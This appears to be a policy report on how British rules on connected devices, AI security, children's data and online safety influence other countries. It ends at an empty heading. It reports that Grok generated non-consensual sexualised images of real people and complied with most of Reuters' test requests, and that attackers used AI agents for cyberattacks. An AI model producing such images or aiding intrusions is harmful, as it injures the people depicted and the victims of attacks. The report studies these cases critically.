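Customers can sometimes achieve the same result without a law. Copper Horse also tracks 48 manufacturers of connected devices for businesses, which the British rules for consumer products do not cover. In 2025, 44 of them had a policy. Businesses are probably more likely than households to ask about security before they buy.

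### From a policy to fewer attacks

A disclosure policy prevents an attack only if someone finds the flaw and reports it, the manufacturer fixes it, and the device receives the update before a criminal exploits the flaw. The survey covers only whether manufacturers publish a way to contact them.

Some policies fail in practice. Casio passed the stricter test even though nobody outside the company could open its new reporting form when Neve and Rogers tried it, because Casio had set the permissions wrongly. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, handled only 11% of reports within the times recommended by the platform that hosts its policy, and Weber, a barbecue company that seems to have adopted a policy because of the British law, handled 33%. Qardio, a maker of heart monitors, was among the 136 companies that passed in 2025, although it had apparently stopped shipping products the year before.

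The stricter test is also a poor guide to which companies are secure. In 2025 Apple, Amazon and Sony failed its second part because they gave no timelines. Hangzhou XiongMai, a Chinese company whose camera components were among those Mirai infected most, passed both parts. XiongMai may well have improved since 2016, but few security experts would conclude that its cameras are safer than Apple's products.

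Data on actual compromises would be far more useful. Neve and Rogers mention one case, in which hackers stole the details of 7.5 million customers of boAt, an Indian maker of earphones and smartwatches, in 2024, although the company had a disclosure policy. One breach is little evidence about policies in general, and this one involved customer records, not necessarily devices.

A proper test would compare infections among devices sold in Britain before and after April 2024 with infections among similar devices sold elsewhere. It would need to separate new devices from old ones, because a camera bought in 2019 may still have its factory password. The test is more likely to detect an effect from the ban on shared passwords than from the rule on disclosure policies, because the ban removes the weakness that Mirai exploited, and nobody has to report or repair it first.

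### The same route for AI

The British government has taken its code on the cyber security of AI down the same path, and faster.

| Stage | Connected devices | Cyber security of AI |
|---|---|---|
| British code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| Binding British law | April 2024, in part | None |

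The UK government planned a global standard from the start. Its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) describes the code as the first part of a two-part plan and the standard as the second. A consultation on the draft code drew 123 responses, five of them from governments. NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* reports that 80% supported the approach and 11% opposed it. Respondents mostly wanted more help implementing the code, so the government commissioned a guide.

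ETSI turned the code into a specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles and 72 items that companies can track (ETSI, 2025). National standards bodies then commented and voted on whether to make it a European standard (Hall, *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*). They approved it as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025.

The table lists the 13 principles in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), with one requirement from each phase of an AI system's life.

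| Phase | Principles | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats<br>2. Design for security as well as performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility | Give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate | Record where public training data came from, in case someone has tampered with it |
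| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Tell users how the company will use and store their data |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and repairs<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Log what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Securely delete data when retiring a model |

The ETSI standard's wording is nearly the same as the British code's. One addition explains how the standard's roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act, so that companies subject to both can tell which duties are theirs. Britain has given up some control in return, because the UK government promises in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to update the British code to mirror the ETSI standard. Future changes may therefore start at ETSI and then be copied into the British code.

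### One principle applied to a chatbot

Suppose a small online retailer builds a chatbot on another company's language model to recommend products and track orders. Under the standard, the retailer would probably count as both a developer and a system operator, because it adapts an AI system and runs it. It would then have six things to do under the sixth principle, on securing the infrastructure. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples for this kind of business.

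The retailer first limits who can change the chatbot's instructions, settings and product data, and who can access the account used to reach the language model. It then caps how many requests a visitor can send, so that nobody can use the chatbot to attack the model behind it. Staff develop new versions separately from the live service and test them with invented data instead of real customer records.

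Copper Horse has been counting how many device manufacturers meet the fourth requirement. To meet it, the retailer publishes a policy on how researchers can report a flaw and when they can expect an answer. It also writes and rehearses a plan for incidents. If someone tricks the chatbot into giving harmful answers, staff isolate the malicious requests and tighten the checks on what users type. If the model supplier fails, the chatbot switches to another supplier or to answers that staff have written in advance.

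Finally, the retailer checks its cloud contract. Sotiropoulos describes a company that changed suppliers because its first supplier would not agree to terms such as a ban on training on customers' data. This step is a recommendation, while the other five are requirements for anyone who wants to claim compliance.

All this makes it harder for criminals to hijack the chatbot or steal data through it, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from writing scam messages with a different model. Sotiropoulos treats misuse as outside the guide's scope, although some measures, such as request limits and activity logs, also make misuse harder. A country that adopts EN 304 223 should expect more protection against attacks on AI systems than against attacks that use them. The exception is when criminals hijack a system and use it against other people, for example by making a shop's chatbot send customers to a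 fake payment page.

The device survey also suggests that a voluntary AI code will spread slowly. Four years after the British device code appeared, only 27% of manufacturers had a disclosure policy, one of the code's cheapest provisions to meet. AI companies may do better if they sell mainly to businesses that ask about security. Researchers could check this with the same method, because the AI standard also requires a public disclosure policy. A government that ordered such a count before adopting the standard would have a baseline for judging the standard's effect.

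### Adoption by late 2026 and EU law

National standards bodies have been quick to formally adopt EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Estonia's version has been valid since 31 December 2025. Slovenia published the standard a week later, and Serbia, which is outside the EU, published the same text in March 2026. National bodies had until 30 September to endorse the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it.

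These endorsements are routine in the European standards system. They give a company in Tallinn or Belgrade a national reference number to cite in a contract, but they do not oblige anyone to follow the standard. It will matter more if public buyers require it of suppliers, or if a government uses it for a label, as Singapore and Finland did with the device standard. Hall recommended that organisations cite it in procurement and supplier requirements.

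A European standard does not automatically have legal force in the EU. Regulators presume that a product meets the law's requirements if it follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, which helps companies. The Estonian entry for EN 304 223 does not link it to any EU directive or regulation, so a company that follows it would apparently not get this presumption under the AI Act.

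The European Commission has asked for a different standard to help providers of high-risk AI systems meet the AI Act's cyber security requirements. Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, put a draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, out for comment in May 2026 and planned to publish the standard in January 2027. It covers threats specific to AI, such as tampering with training data, and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. A hospital supplier that already follows EN 304 223 would have done some of the work, but would still need to check its system against the new standard.

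Something similar is happening with connected devices. The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all hardware and software with a digital element, and its main duties apply from December 2027. In August 2026, ETSI began approving 17 standards to support the act (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first such standard to 18 November.

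The EU's version of a British idea may be weaker in places. Panesar and colleagues criticised a draft standard on handling security flaws because it would let manufacturers direct reports of flaws to an ordinary customer service address. In their experience this has been disastrous, since customer service staff seldom know what to do with these reports.

EN 304 223 is still a sensible choice for a country outside the EU that wants a short, free text on AI security. A country whose companies sell high-risk AI systems in Europe has more reason to wait for the standard written for the AI Act. Britain may end up with both, because its standards body belongs to CEN and CENELEC, whose rules would require it to publish the EU's standard as a British one.

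## Product audits: the British children's design code and its copies

Online platforms, like device makers, have changed their products after Britain issued a code. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all made young users' accounts or videos more private in the months before a British code on children's data took full effect in September 2021. Two audits of such changes offer fairly good evidence that the code influenced what companies did in Britain. The evidence that it protected children in other countries is weaker, and neither audit measured harm.

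### What the code requires

The Age Appropriate Design Code began as an amendment that Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online, proposed to a data protection bill. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote the code. It came into force in September 2020, and companies then had a year to comply. It covers any online service that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the service is meant for adults.

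The code has 15 standards. Default settings must give children a high level of privacy unless the company can show a compelling reason to do otherwise. Location tracking and profiling (automatically analysing people's data to predict their interests or behaviour) are off by default. Services may not nudge children into giving up more data than necessary. Companies must also assess the risks of using children's data. A company that does not know its users' ages can estimate them or give everyone the protections meant for children.

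The code does not cover content itself. It applies to a video about self-harm only if the service uses a child's data to recommend it. Britain dealt with harmful content separately, in the Online Safety Act of 2023.

The code is a useful comparison for AI standards because it is a British rule for a small market that applies to huge platforms based abroad. But courts must take the code into account, and the ICO can fine companies under data protection law. In 2023 it fined TikTok £12.7 million over the data of children under 13, and TikTok appealed. British AI codes lack this legal backing, so a voluntary AI code would probably achieve less.

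### Two audits of what companies changed

*UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, by Mootz and Blocker (2024) of the American non-profit Children and Screens, covers YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Google Search and Amazon's marketplace. Their team read company announcements from May 2018 to September 2023 and counted 91 changes that affected under-18s in Britain and brought a service closer to the code. Of these, 44 concerned safety and wellbeing, 43 age-appropriate design, 31 privacy and 11 screen time, with many changes in more than one group.

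Mootz and Blocker presented these as changes made "because of" the code, but conceded later in the report that they had not confirmed a causal link. The code can hardly explain the six changes that date from 2018, before the ICO published even a draft. One of those six let people report spam in Google's search results. None of the 91 changes came from Amazon.

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), the second audit, was produced for a research centre at the London School of Economics (LSE). It records 128 changes by four companies from 2017 to early 2024. Meta made 61 of them, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. Wood also wrote to 50 companies for information, but only eight replied.

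The timing of the changes is the best evidence that the code mattered. Companies announced 42 of the 128 changes in 2021, more than in any other year. Wood counted 63 changes that protect children by default. Companies announced 25 of these in 2021 and only 12 in all the years before. Many matched the code closely. For example, Google permanently switched off location history for under-18s.

Companies also faced pressure from the European Union's Digital Services Act, proposed in December 2020, and from the online safety law Britain was drafting. Of the announcements Wood studied, four mentioned the Digital Services Act and none mentioned the British code. But a TikTok executive told MPs in September 2020 that the code was "already changing our business operations", and Google told Parliament a year later that it had added protections for children to comply with it.

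The two audits are not fully independent, because Wood checked Mootz and Blocker's list and added a few changes from it. Wood had also overseen the code's development at the ICO, and 5Rights, the charity that Kidron founded, funds the LSE centre. Both audits link to the announcements, so readers can check the counts. A bigger problem is that the counts weight every change equally. Wood's list includes "kindness stickers" in a messaging app for children as well as Instagram's decision to make teenagers' accounts private. The researchers also did not check whether platforms had done what they announced, as Children and Screens' *UK’s Age-Appropriate Design Code Ushers in Nearly 100 Safe Digital Space Changes* acknowledged.

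### Worldwide or only in Britain?

Neither audit sorted the changes by country, which would have shown how far the code had a de facto effect. Only three of the 128 entries in Wood's list name a region, and Wood complained that readers often cannot tell whether a change is global. The table sorts some of the clearer cases.

| Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Instagram made new teenagers' accounts private by default (2021) | Across countries, for under-16s, or under-18s in some places |
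| TikTok adopted "much of" the code voluntarily | United States, according to TikTok |
| Meta stopped advertisers targeting teenagers by gender (2023) | No region given |
| Pinterest ended targeted paid advertising to 13- to 17-year-olds (2023) | Britain and the EU |
| Snap restricted personalised advertising to 13- to 17-year-olds (2023) | Britain and the EU |
| Poki, a games website, reduced tracking and made its settings more private | Britain only |

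So the code had some de facto effect abroad, but it was uneven. Bradford's condition that separate versions must be impractical hardly applies to privacy settings, which a company can easily vary by country, as Instagram did with its age limits. Companies that extended these changes abroad probably did so for other reasons, such as their reputation or pressure from American politicians. TikTok described its voluntary adoption at a US Senate hearing on children's online safety in October 2021, where it had good reason to sound cooperative. At the same hearing, Snap said only that it was looking at how to apply the code outside Britain.

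Money may explain why platforms applied advertising limits in fewer countries. Harvard researchers cited by Wood estimated that six large platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American under-18s in 2022. Making a teenager's account private probably costs a platform much less than giving up targeted advertising. Pinterest and Snap gave it up only in Britain and the EU, where the law restricted it, and Wood thought EU law influenced Pinterest's timing.

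Poki is the clearest case of a change confined to Britain. It offers free games and has more than 60 million users worldwide. 5Rights showed the company that it was tracking children by default and sharing their data with third parties. After eight months of discussions, Poki restricted cookies, stopped tracking precise locations and replaced advertising based on profiles with advertising based on the page a user is viewing. It made these changes for all its British users, including adults, but not for users elsewhere.

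That makes Poki the best evidence that the British rule caused a change, because pressure from elsewhere would not explain why only British users benefited. The limit to British users is also evidence against a de facto effect. Instagram's private accounts reached many more children, but they are weaker evidence that the rule caused a change because they could have had several causes.

How much a country would gain from adopting the code therefore depends on the company. Instagram's teenage users there may already have private accounts. Poki's users would gain more, if the government could persuade Poki to comply.

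### Are children safer?

A follow-up audit, published in May 2026, covered 108 changes on 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026) reports that the four largest companies had shifted from default protections to tools that users must switch on, especially parental controls. Few families use such tools. Snap told US senators that 400,000 (0.67%) of its 60 million users under 18 had parental controls.

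Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggested that the four companies had already built their default protections and were now working on changes that are easier to announce and harder to verify. If so, the shift does not mean that children have lost the earlier protections. On smaller platforms, most new changes were still default protections.

Nobody has shown that this activity has reduced harm. The charity 5Rights Foundation acknowledged in *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* that children's safety "has not yet significantly improved". Only five companies answered the researchers' questions this time, according to the charity's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026).

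Surveys of families are not much more encouraging. The British charity Internet Matters asked children about age checks after new rules under the Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025. Posos Devrani reports that almost half thought the checks were easy to get round, and about a third said they had done so. Parents and children noticed more safety features, according to Digital Watch's *Online Safety Act brings progress, but UK children still face harm online*, but the charity did not find a major improvement in safety. These results mostly concern the newer law, so they are limited evidence about the design code itself. The ICO's final review of its recent work on the code is due in 2026/27, according to its *Children’s code strategy interim impact review* (2025).

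A better study would track a specific harm, such as unwanted messages from adults, among teenagers in Britain and in similar countries before and after 2021. Changes companies made worldwide would hide part of the code's effect, so researchers could focus on companies like Poki that changed only their British service.

The code also contains little about AI, and Posos Devrani notes that the ICO has not updated it to cover AI systems. The code's general rules on data still apply to chatbots, and in October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of its chatbot, My AI, to users aged 13 to 17. But a government that copied the code to protect children from AI would have to write most of the AI guidance itself.

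### The copy in California

California passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in September 2022, drawing heavily on the British code. The act was due to take effect in July 2024, but NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap and Amazon, sued, and a federal court blocked the act in September 2023. Several NetChoice members had praised the British code.

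NetChoice relied mainly on the First Amendment, the American constitution's guarantee of free speech. The case has been twice to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In 2024 the court kept the block on the act's risk assessments, which required companies to consider whether children might see harmful content. According to NetChoice, the judges thought this requirement likely violated the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak. Britain's risk assessments concern the use of data, which is easier to defend in an American court. The ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, said in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* that the court had made clear that privacy rules often do not violate the constitution if they do not depend on content.

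The lower court blocked the act again in March 2025. A year later the Ninth Circuit narrowed that order, as Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains. The table shows the status of the main provisions after that ruling.

| Californian provision | British counterpart | Position after the ruling of 12 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The act covers services children are likely to use | Same scope | No longer blocked |
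| High-privacy default settings | Standard 7 | No longer blocked |
| Estimating users' ages, or protecting everyone | Standard 3 | No longer blocked, but back before the lower court |
| Limits on using children's data | Standards 5, 8, 9 and 12 | Blocked as too vague |
| Ban on manipulative design ("dark patterns") | Standard 13 | Blocked as too vague |
| Assessing risks to children | Standard 2 | Blocked since 2023 on free speech grounds |

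Both sides could claim a victory. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked. Supporters of the act could point to the default settings, the part of the British code with the clearest effect on companies. But companies may not have to adopt those settings soon. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California had agreed not to enforce the act during an earlier round of the case and could do so again. NetChoice's timeline lists no ruling after March 2026. Another federal appeals court was considering some of the same issues and might disagree, according to Daily Journal's *9th Circuit partly blocks California child online safety law* (2026).

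### Same words, different law

A clause on children's data shows how British wording can fail in an American court. Under the British code, companies should not disclose this data unless they can demonstrate a compelling reason, "taking account of the best interests of the child". California's act restricts collecting, selling, sharing or keeping data that a service does not need, unless the business can demonstrate a compelling reason why doing so is in the best interests of children likely to use the service.

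The two clauses look almost the same, but California's is a little stricter because the company must show that its reason serves children's interests, while a British company only has to consider those interests. A service with users aged 8 to 17 might find it hard to show this, since what helps a teenager may not help a younger child. The Ninth Circuit found the Californian restrictions too vague, and *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*, from the American privacy group EPIC, identifies the phrase "best interest of children" as part of the problem. EPIC wants the legislature to delete the phrase and keep the restrictions.

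In Britain, the phrase has a good deal of legal support. It derives from the United Nations convention on children's rights, which Britain has ratified and the United States has not. The ICO has published a tool to help companies apply it. By May 2024 the regulator had also written to 55 companies about the code, assessed 44 and audited 11. Mootz and Blocker argued that the code's wording is deliberately open to let companies find their own ways to comply. Such wording can work for a regulator that advises companies, but it is much riskier in a statute that a state attorney general enforces through the courts, especially where the constitution strongly protects speech.

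Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina left the vague terms out of their versions of the code, according to EPIC, so NetChoice cannot easily use the Californian ruling against them. Maryland's legislature passed a code in April 2024 that still requires companies to consider children's best interests, and NetChoice challenged it in court in 2025. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in Maryland, but NetChoice can cite them there.

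Ireland had an easier time because it already had the necessary law. Its data protection regulator issued guidance in 2021 with elements similar to the British code. The guidance is not binding, but the EU's data protection law is. In 2023 the regulator used that law to fine TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts were public by default. A government considering a British AI code should check whether it has a law and a regulator that could enforce the code's standards, because Britain cannot supply either.

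## Case reports: misuse across borders and compliance country by country

Some companies restrict harmful AI features only in countries where the law forbids them. In January 2026 the social network X announced that it would do this for certain sexualised images of real people, which gave countries without a relevant law a reason to copy Britain's. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 give them less reason to copy British rules for AI developers, because British officials found that the attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access, which such rules hardly affect.

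### Grok's images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, which Musk also owns, can prompt it in a public reply. After xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images in December 2025, people began asking it to undress women in photos, and it posted the results in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explained that this was worse than earlier tools because an abuser could do with one public message what used to require finding a tool, uploading a photo, making the fake in private and then posting it somewhere.

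The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to Particle.news' *Watchdog Says Grok Generated 3 Million Sexualized Images in 11 Days*, the group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images, so the figure for children rests on about 100 sampled images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group did not look at users' prompts, so its total may include pictures of people who do not exist.

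Chan (2026) reported on 6 January, in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, that governments had reacted quickly. Malaysia and Indonesia were the first to block Grok. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations in January.

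xAI first limited image editing to paying users, on 9 January. Five days later X announced two more restrictions, which DW quoted. Grok's public account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whichever country the user was in. X would also "geoblock" (block according to the user's apparent location) the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images were illegal. A country with no relevant law was therefore supposed to get the first protection but not the second.

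X did not say which countries had the second restriction, and The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026) noted that this was unclear. Even Britain's position was uncertain. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent, including an AI-generated one, was already a crime there, but creating such an image did not become a crime until 6 February. In *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*, the British online safety charity SWGfL welcomed the restrictions but complained that protection had again come only after the abuse.

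### How well the restrictions worked

Nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States tested Grok on 14–16 January and 27–28 January, using photos of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and often told the chatbot that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round (82%) and 29 of 43 in the second (67%), according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

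Reuters combined the results from the two countries, so readers cannot tell whether Grok refused more often in Britain. That comparison would have been better evidence of a national law's effect than anything X announced. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, which American law might cover. A country that wants to stop humiliating pictures of people in underwear needs an offence that clearly includes them.

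The reporters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing images on the same scale but had not stopped. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model picked out likely sexualised images of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of these cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so some of the images may have been consensual.

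The fall was probably large, but this 3% is not directly comparable with the campaign group's estimate that 65% of Grok's images were sexualised. The campaign group counted all sexualised images, while the academics counted only those where a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person. The academics' definition was also probably broader than many criminal laws. In one of their examples, the user asked Grok to open the top two buttons of a shirt.

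A small number of users caused much of the remaining problem. Of the 839 users, the 170 who made repeated requests accounted for 56% of the confirmed cases. X could have suspended these repeat offenders without a new law, which would have prevented many of the cases, at least until the users opened new accounts.

### What copying British law would have added

Britain had separate laws for platforms and for the people who make the images. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, limit its spread and remove it quickly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

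The act has a large gap in its coverage of chatbots. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The act's rules on illegal content apply when users share an image with one another or find it through a search, but not when a chatbot makes it for one person in private. Any country that copied the act word for word would have the same gap. The Information Commissioner's Office was able to investigate xAI as well as X because data protection law covers how a company uses people's photos. Countries with similar data protection laws may already have that power.

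The criminal law is simpler to copy. Since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent. Andrews traced the offence to the Data (Use and Access) Act in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK nonconsensual explicit deepfake ban*. Possessing a sexual image of a child is illegal whether or not AI made it. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, also contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images. That offence would be harder to use against a general chatbot with poor safeguards because it is aimed at specialised tools.

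A country that already had a clear offence of creating these images would have qualified for X's second restriction without investigating anyone. But its government would have had to trust X to apply the restriction or run its own checks. Ofcom chose to check, and according to Digital Policy Alert, it planned to audit X and Grok in February and March using accounts and devices that its own staff controlled. A smaller regulator could probably afford a similar audit.

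Governments could also put pressure on X without British law. Particle.news reported that Malaysia restored access to Grok after receiving confirmation of extra safeguards, and that the Philippines said it would end its ban once xAI removed the functions locally. A ban also punishes lawful users and would be hard to justify in countries with strong protection for free speech, but it works quickly. Ofcom had made no finding on Grok by October, nine months after it opened its case, though it had persuaded X to fix a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography.

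The restrictions X announced on 14 January are also hard to attribute to Britain. They came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, but X was also under pressure from bans in Asia and bad publicity worldwide. The AI standards that Britain promotes abroad played no visible part, since Ofcom was enforcing ordinary binding law backed by fines.

### Services that leave instead of improving

Britain's experience with smaller websites supports the case for national laws more clearly. In April 2024 the British government announced that it would make creating sexual deepfakes a crime. The largest deepfake abuse site then blocked British users, and a well-known "nudify" app, which turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes, later did the same. *New Criminal Offence to Create Deepfake Porn* (McGlynn, 2024) called the first withdrawal dramatic. Both services left before Britain had a new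 law to enforce, but the deepfake site did not close altogether until May 2025.

Formal enforcement has often had the same result. In May 2025, Ofcom began investigating Itai Tech, which runs a nudification site, and the company soon blocked British users. Ofcom (2025) fined it £50,000 for having no effective age checks and £5,000 for ignoring a request for information. According to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025), the company paid and Ofcom closed the case. Ofcom used a rule that protects children from seeing pornography, so the case did not test whether the site could lawfully make fake nudes of adults.

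The table adds cases from Ofcom (2025), Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) and Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Several of the services are unrelated to AI, but they had the same choice between improving and leaving.

| Service | What the regulator did | How the service responded |
|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech's nudification site | Ofcom investigated and fined it | Blocked British users |
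| Four file-sharing services | Ofcom investigated their measures against child abuse images | Blocked British users |
| Two other file-sharing services | Ofcom raised similar concerns | Installed software that detects known abuse images |
| A suicide forum | Ofcom investigated | Blocked British users |
| Nine sites showing violence or suicide content | Ofcom contacted them without a formal investigation | Seven blocked British users and two added age checks |
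| Three nudification services run by a British company | eSafety issued a formal warning | Left Australia, then returned under a new owner with age checks |

Of the 17 services that dealt with Ofcom, 13 blocked British users and four improved their protections. Two of those four introduced age checks to keep out British children. Probably only the other two, file-sharing services that added new detection software, made changes that helped people in other countries much. Ofcom chose which cases to publicise, so the proportions may not be typical. Still, Ofcom accepts a country block as compliance, and a block is usually cheaper than rebuilding a service.

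For a country without its own law, this is close to the worst result, because the site stays open to its residents and British enforcement may leave the operator more dependent on them. A government that wants the same protection must itself threaten the operator.

Australia acted against nudification services under its own rules, without copying Britain's. In September 2025, its regulator, eSafety, issued a formal warning about services that people had used to make sexual images of schoolchildren and that were getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. By June 2026, seven of the most-used nudification services in the country were offline or complying with the rules, according to MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026). When it acted against another service, eSafety said it can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million and have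 search engines remove links. The first company it warned was based in Britain, so being near British regulators had not kept its services out of Australian schools.

A country block protects people from abusers inside the country. This helps a good deal in schools, where the victim and the person making the image usually live in the same town. But it doesn't stop a man abroad from uploading a photo of a woman in Leeds. A similar law in his country would protect her better, so Britain has its own interest in persuading other governments to act.

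### Getting round a country block

Most blocks check the internet address of the visitor's connection, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make the visitor appear to be somewhere else. Visits to pornography sites from Britain fell sharply after age checks began in July 2025. Hanne Stegeman of the University of Exeter thought some people were probably using VPNs to avoid the checks, according to GB News' *Adult websites see complete collapse in UK visitors*. The drop in recorded visits therefore overstates the drop in use.

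People can also move to a site that ignores the law. When Ofcom chose new pornography sites to investigate in November 2025, it took into account large increases in their traffic since the checks began. The suicide forum in the table at first showed British visitors how to get round its own block, but removed this information after Ofcom objected. Even so, Ofcom judged that blocks had made British users much less likely to see illegal or harmful content. It gave no figures, but its judgement is plausible for people who are merely curious. In June 2026, eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* made a similar argument for making access harder, especially in schools.

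More determined abusers can do without the commercial services. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found 156 small add-on files on the forum 4chan that adapt image models to depict 141 female celebrities. Reddit users had shared links to 54 commercial nudification apps. A regulator can fine an app's owner or have the app's payments cut off, but it has far less power over a file that thousands of people may already have saved. Ofcom has struggled even with 4chan itself, which it fined £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering a request for information.

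The best evidence on displacement comes from the United States. In late April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for such material, closed after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) combined data on other kinds of pornography on each of three other forums to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events. Actual activity was at or above the estimate on all three, and the increases lasted.

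The result is evidence against the idea that a new law and the loss of one big site will reduce abuse by themselves. It is weaker evidence about a law that a regulator enforces, because the data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to comply with the act's removal rules, and the researchers saw no sign that the forums were taking images down. Image generators were also improving quickly, which could have increased deepfakes without affecting other pornography, making the law look less effective than it was. On one forum, activity had started to rise before either event.

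Britain has since strengthened its rules on the spread of images. Ofcom (2026) announced that platforms had to use "hash matching", or something equally effective, by 30 September 2026. The software turns a reported image into a digital fingerprint and blocks uploads that match it. This can stop a fake from spreading to other platforms, but it cannot detect a new one that Grok has just made. Research by SWGfL, which runs the fingerprint database that Ofcom recommends, suggests that more than 369,000 women in Britain suffer intimate image abuse each year. Demand on SWGfL's helpline is still growing sharply, which could mean more abuse, more victims coming forward, or both.

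### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, though the methods were not new.

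Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with under 7 a day in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a proportion. One attack on a shared supplier can produce reports from dozens of its customers, so the number of separate attacks may have grown less than the number of reports.

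The FBI issued a warning on 5 December. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) dates the AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide to October or earlier.

Adopting British rules for AI developers would have done little to stop these attackers from getting models. If a hacker downloads an open-weight model in one country and attacks a hospital in another, the hospital's government can't ask a developer to cut off the hacker's access. Open-weight models now trail the leading closed models by only a few months. Resold access is a little easier to control, because the company running the model can close suspicious accounts, which protects hospitals in every country.

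The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This mostly means installing updates promptly, limiting who can access important systems and keeping backups. Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme that began in 2014 and is not specific to AI, covers some of these practices. The European standard that was developed from Britain's AI security code would help a hospital protect its chatbot, but not the old server that holds its patient records.

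The NCSC's judgement is encouraging, but British organisations have had this advice for years, in their own language and from their own government, and attackers still found many that had not followed it. A foreign government could translate the advice in a month, but getting thousands of hospitals, councils and small companies to act on it would take much longer and cost far more.

Britain, Japan and the United States all had AI institutes before the attacks, and all three belong to the Network. Whether membership reduced the attacks is unknown, because there are no comparable figures from a similar country without an institute. Countries with good reporting systems also look worse than they should, because a country that does not require companies to report breaches might have had just as many attacks but recorded only a few.

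### Where each chain breaks

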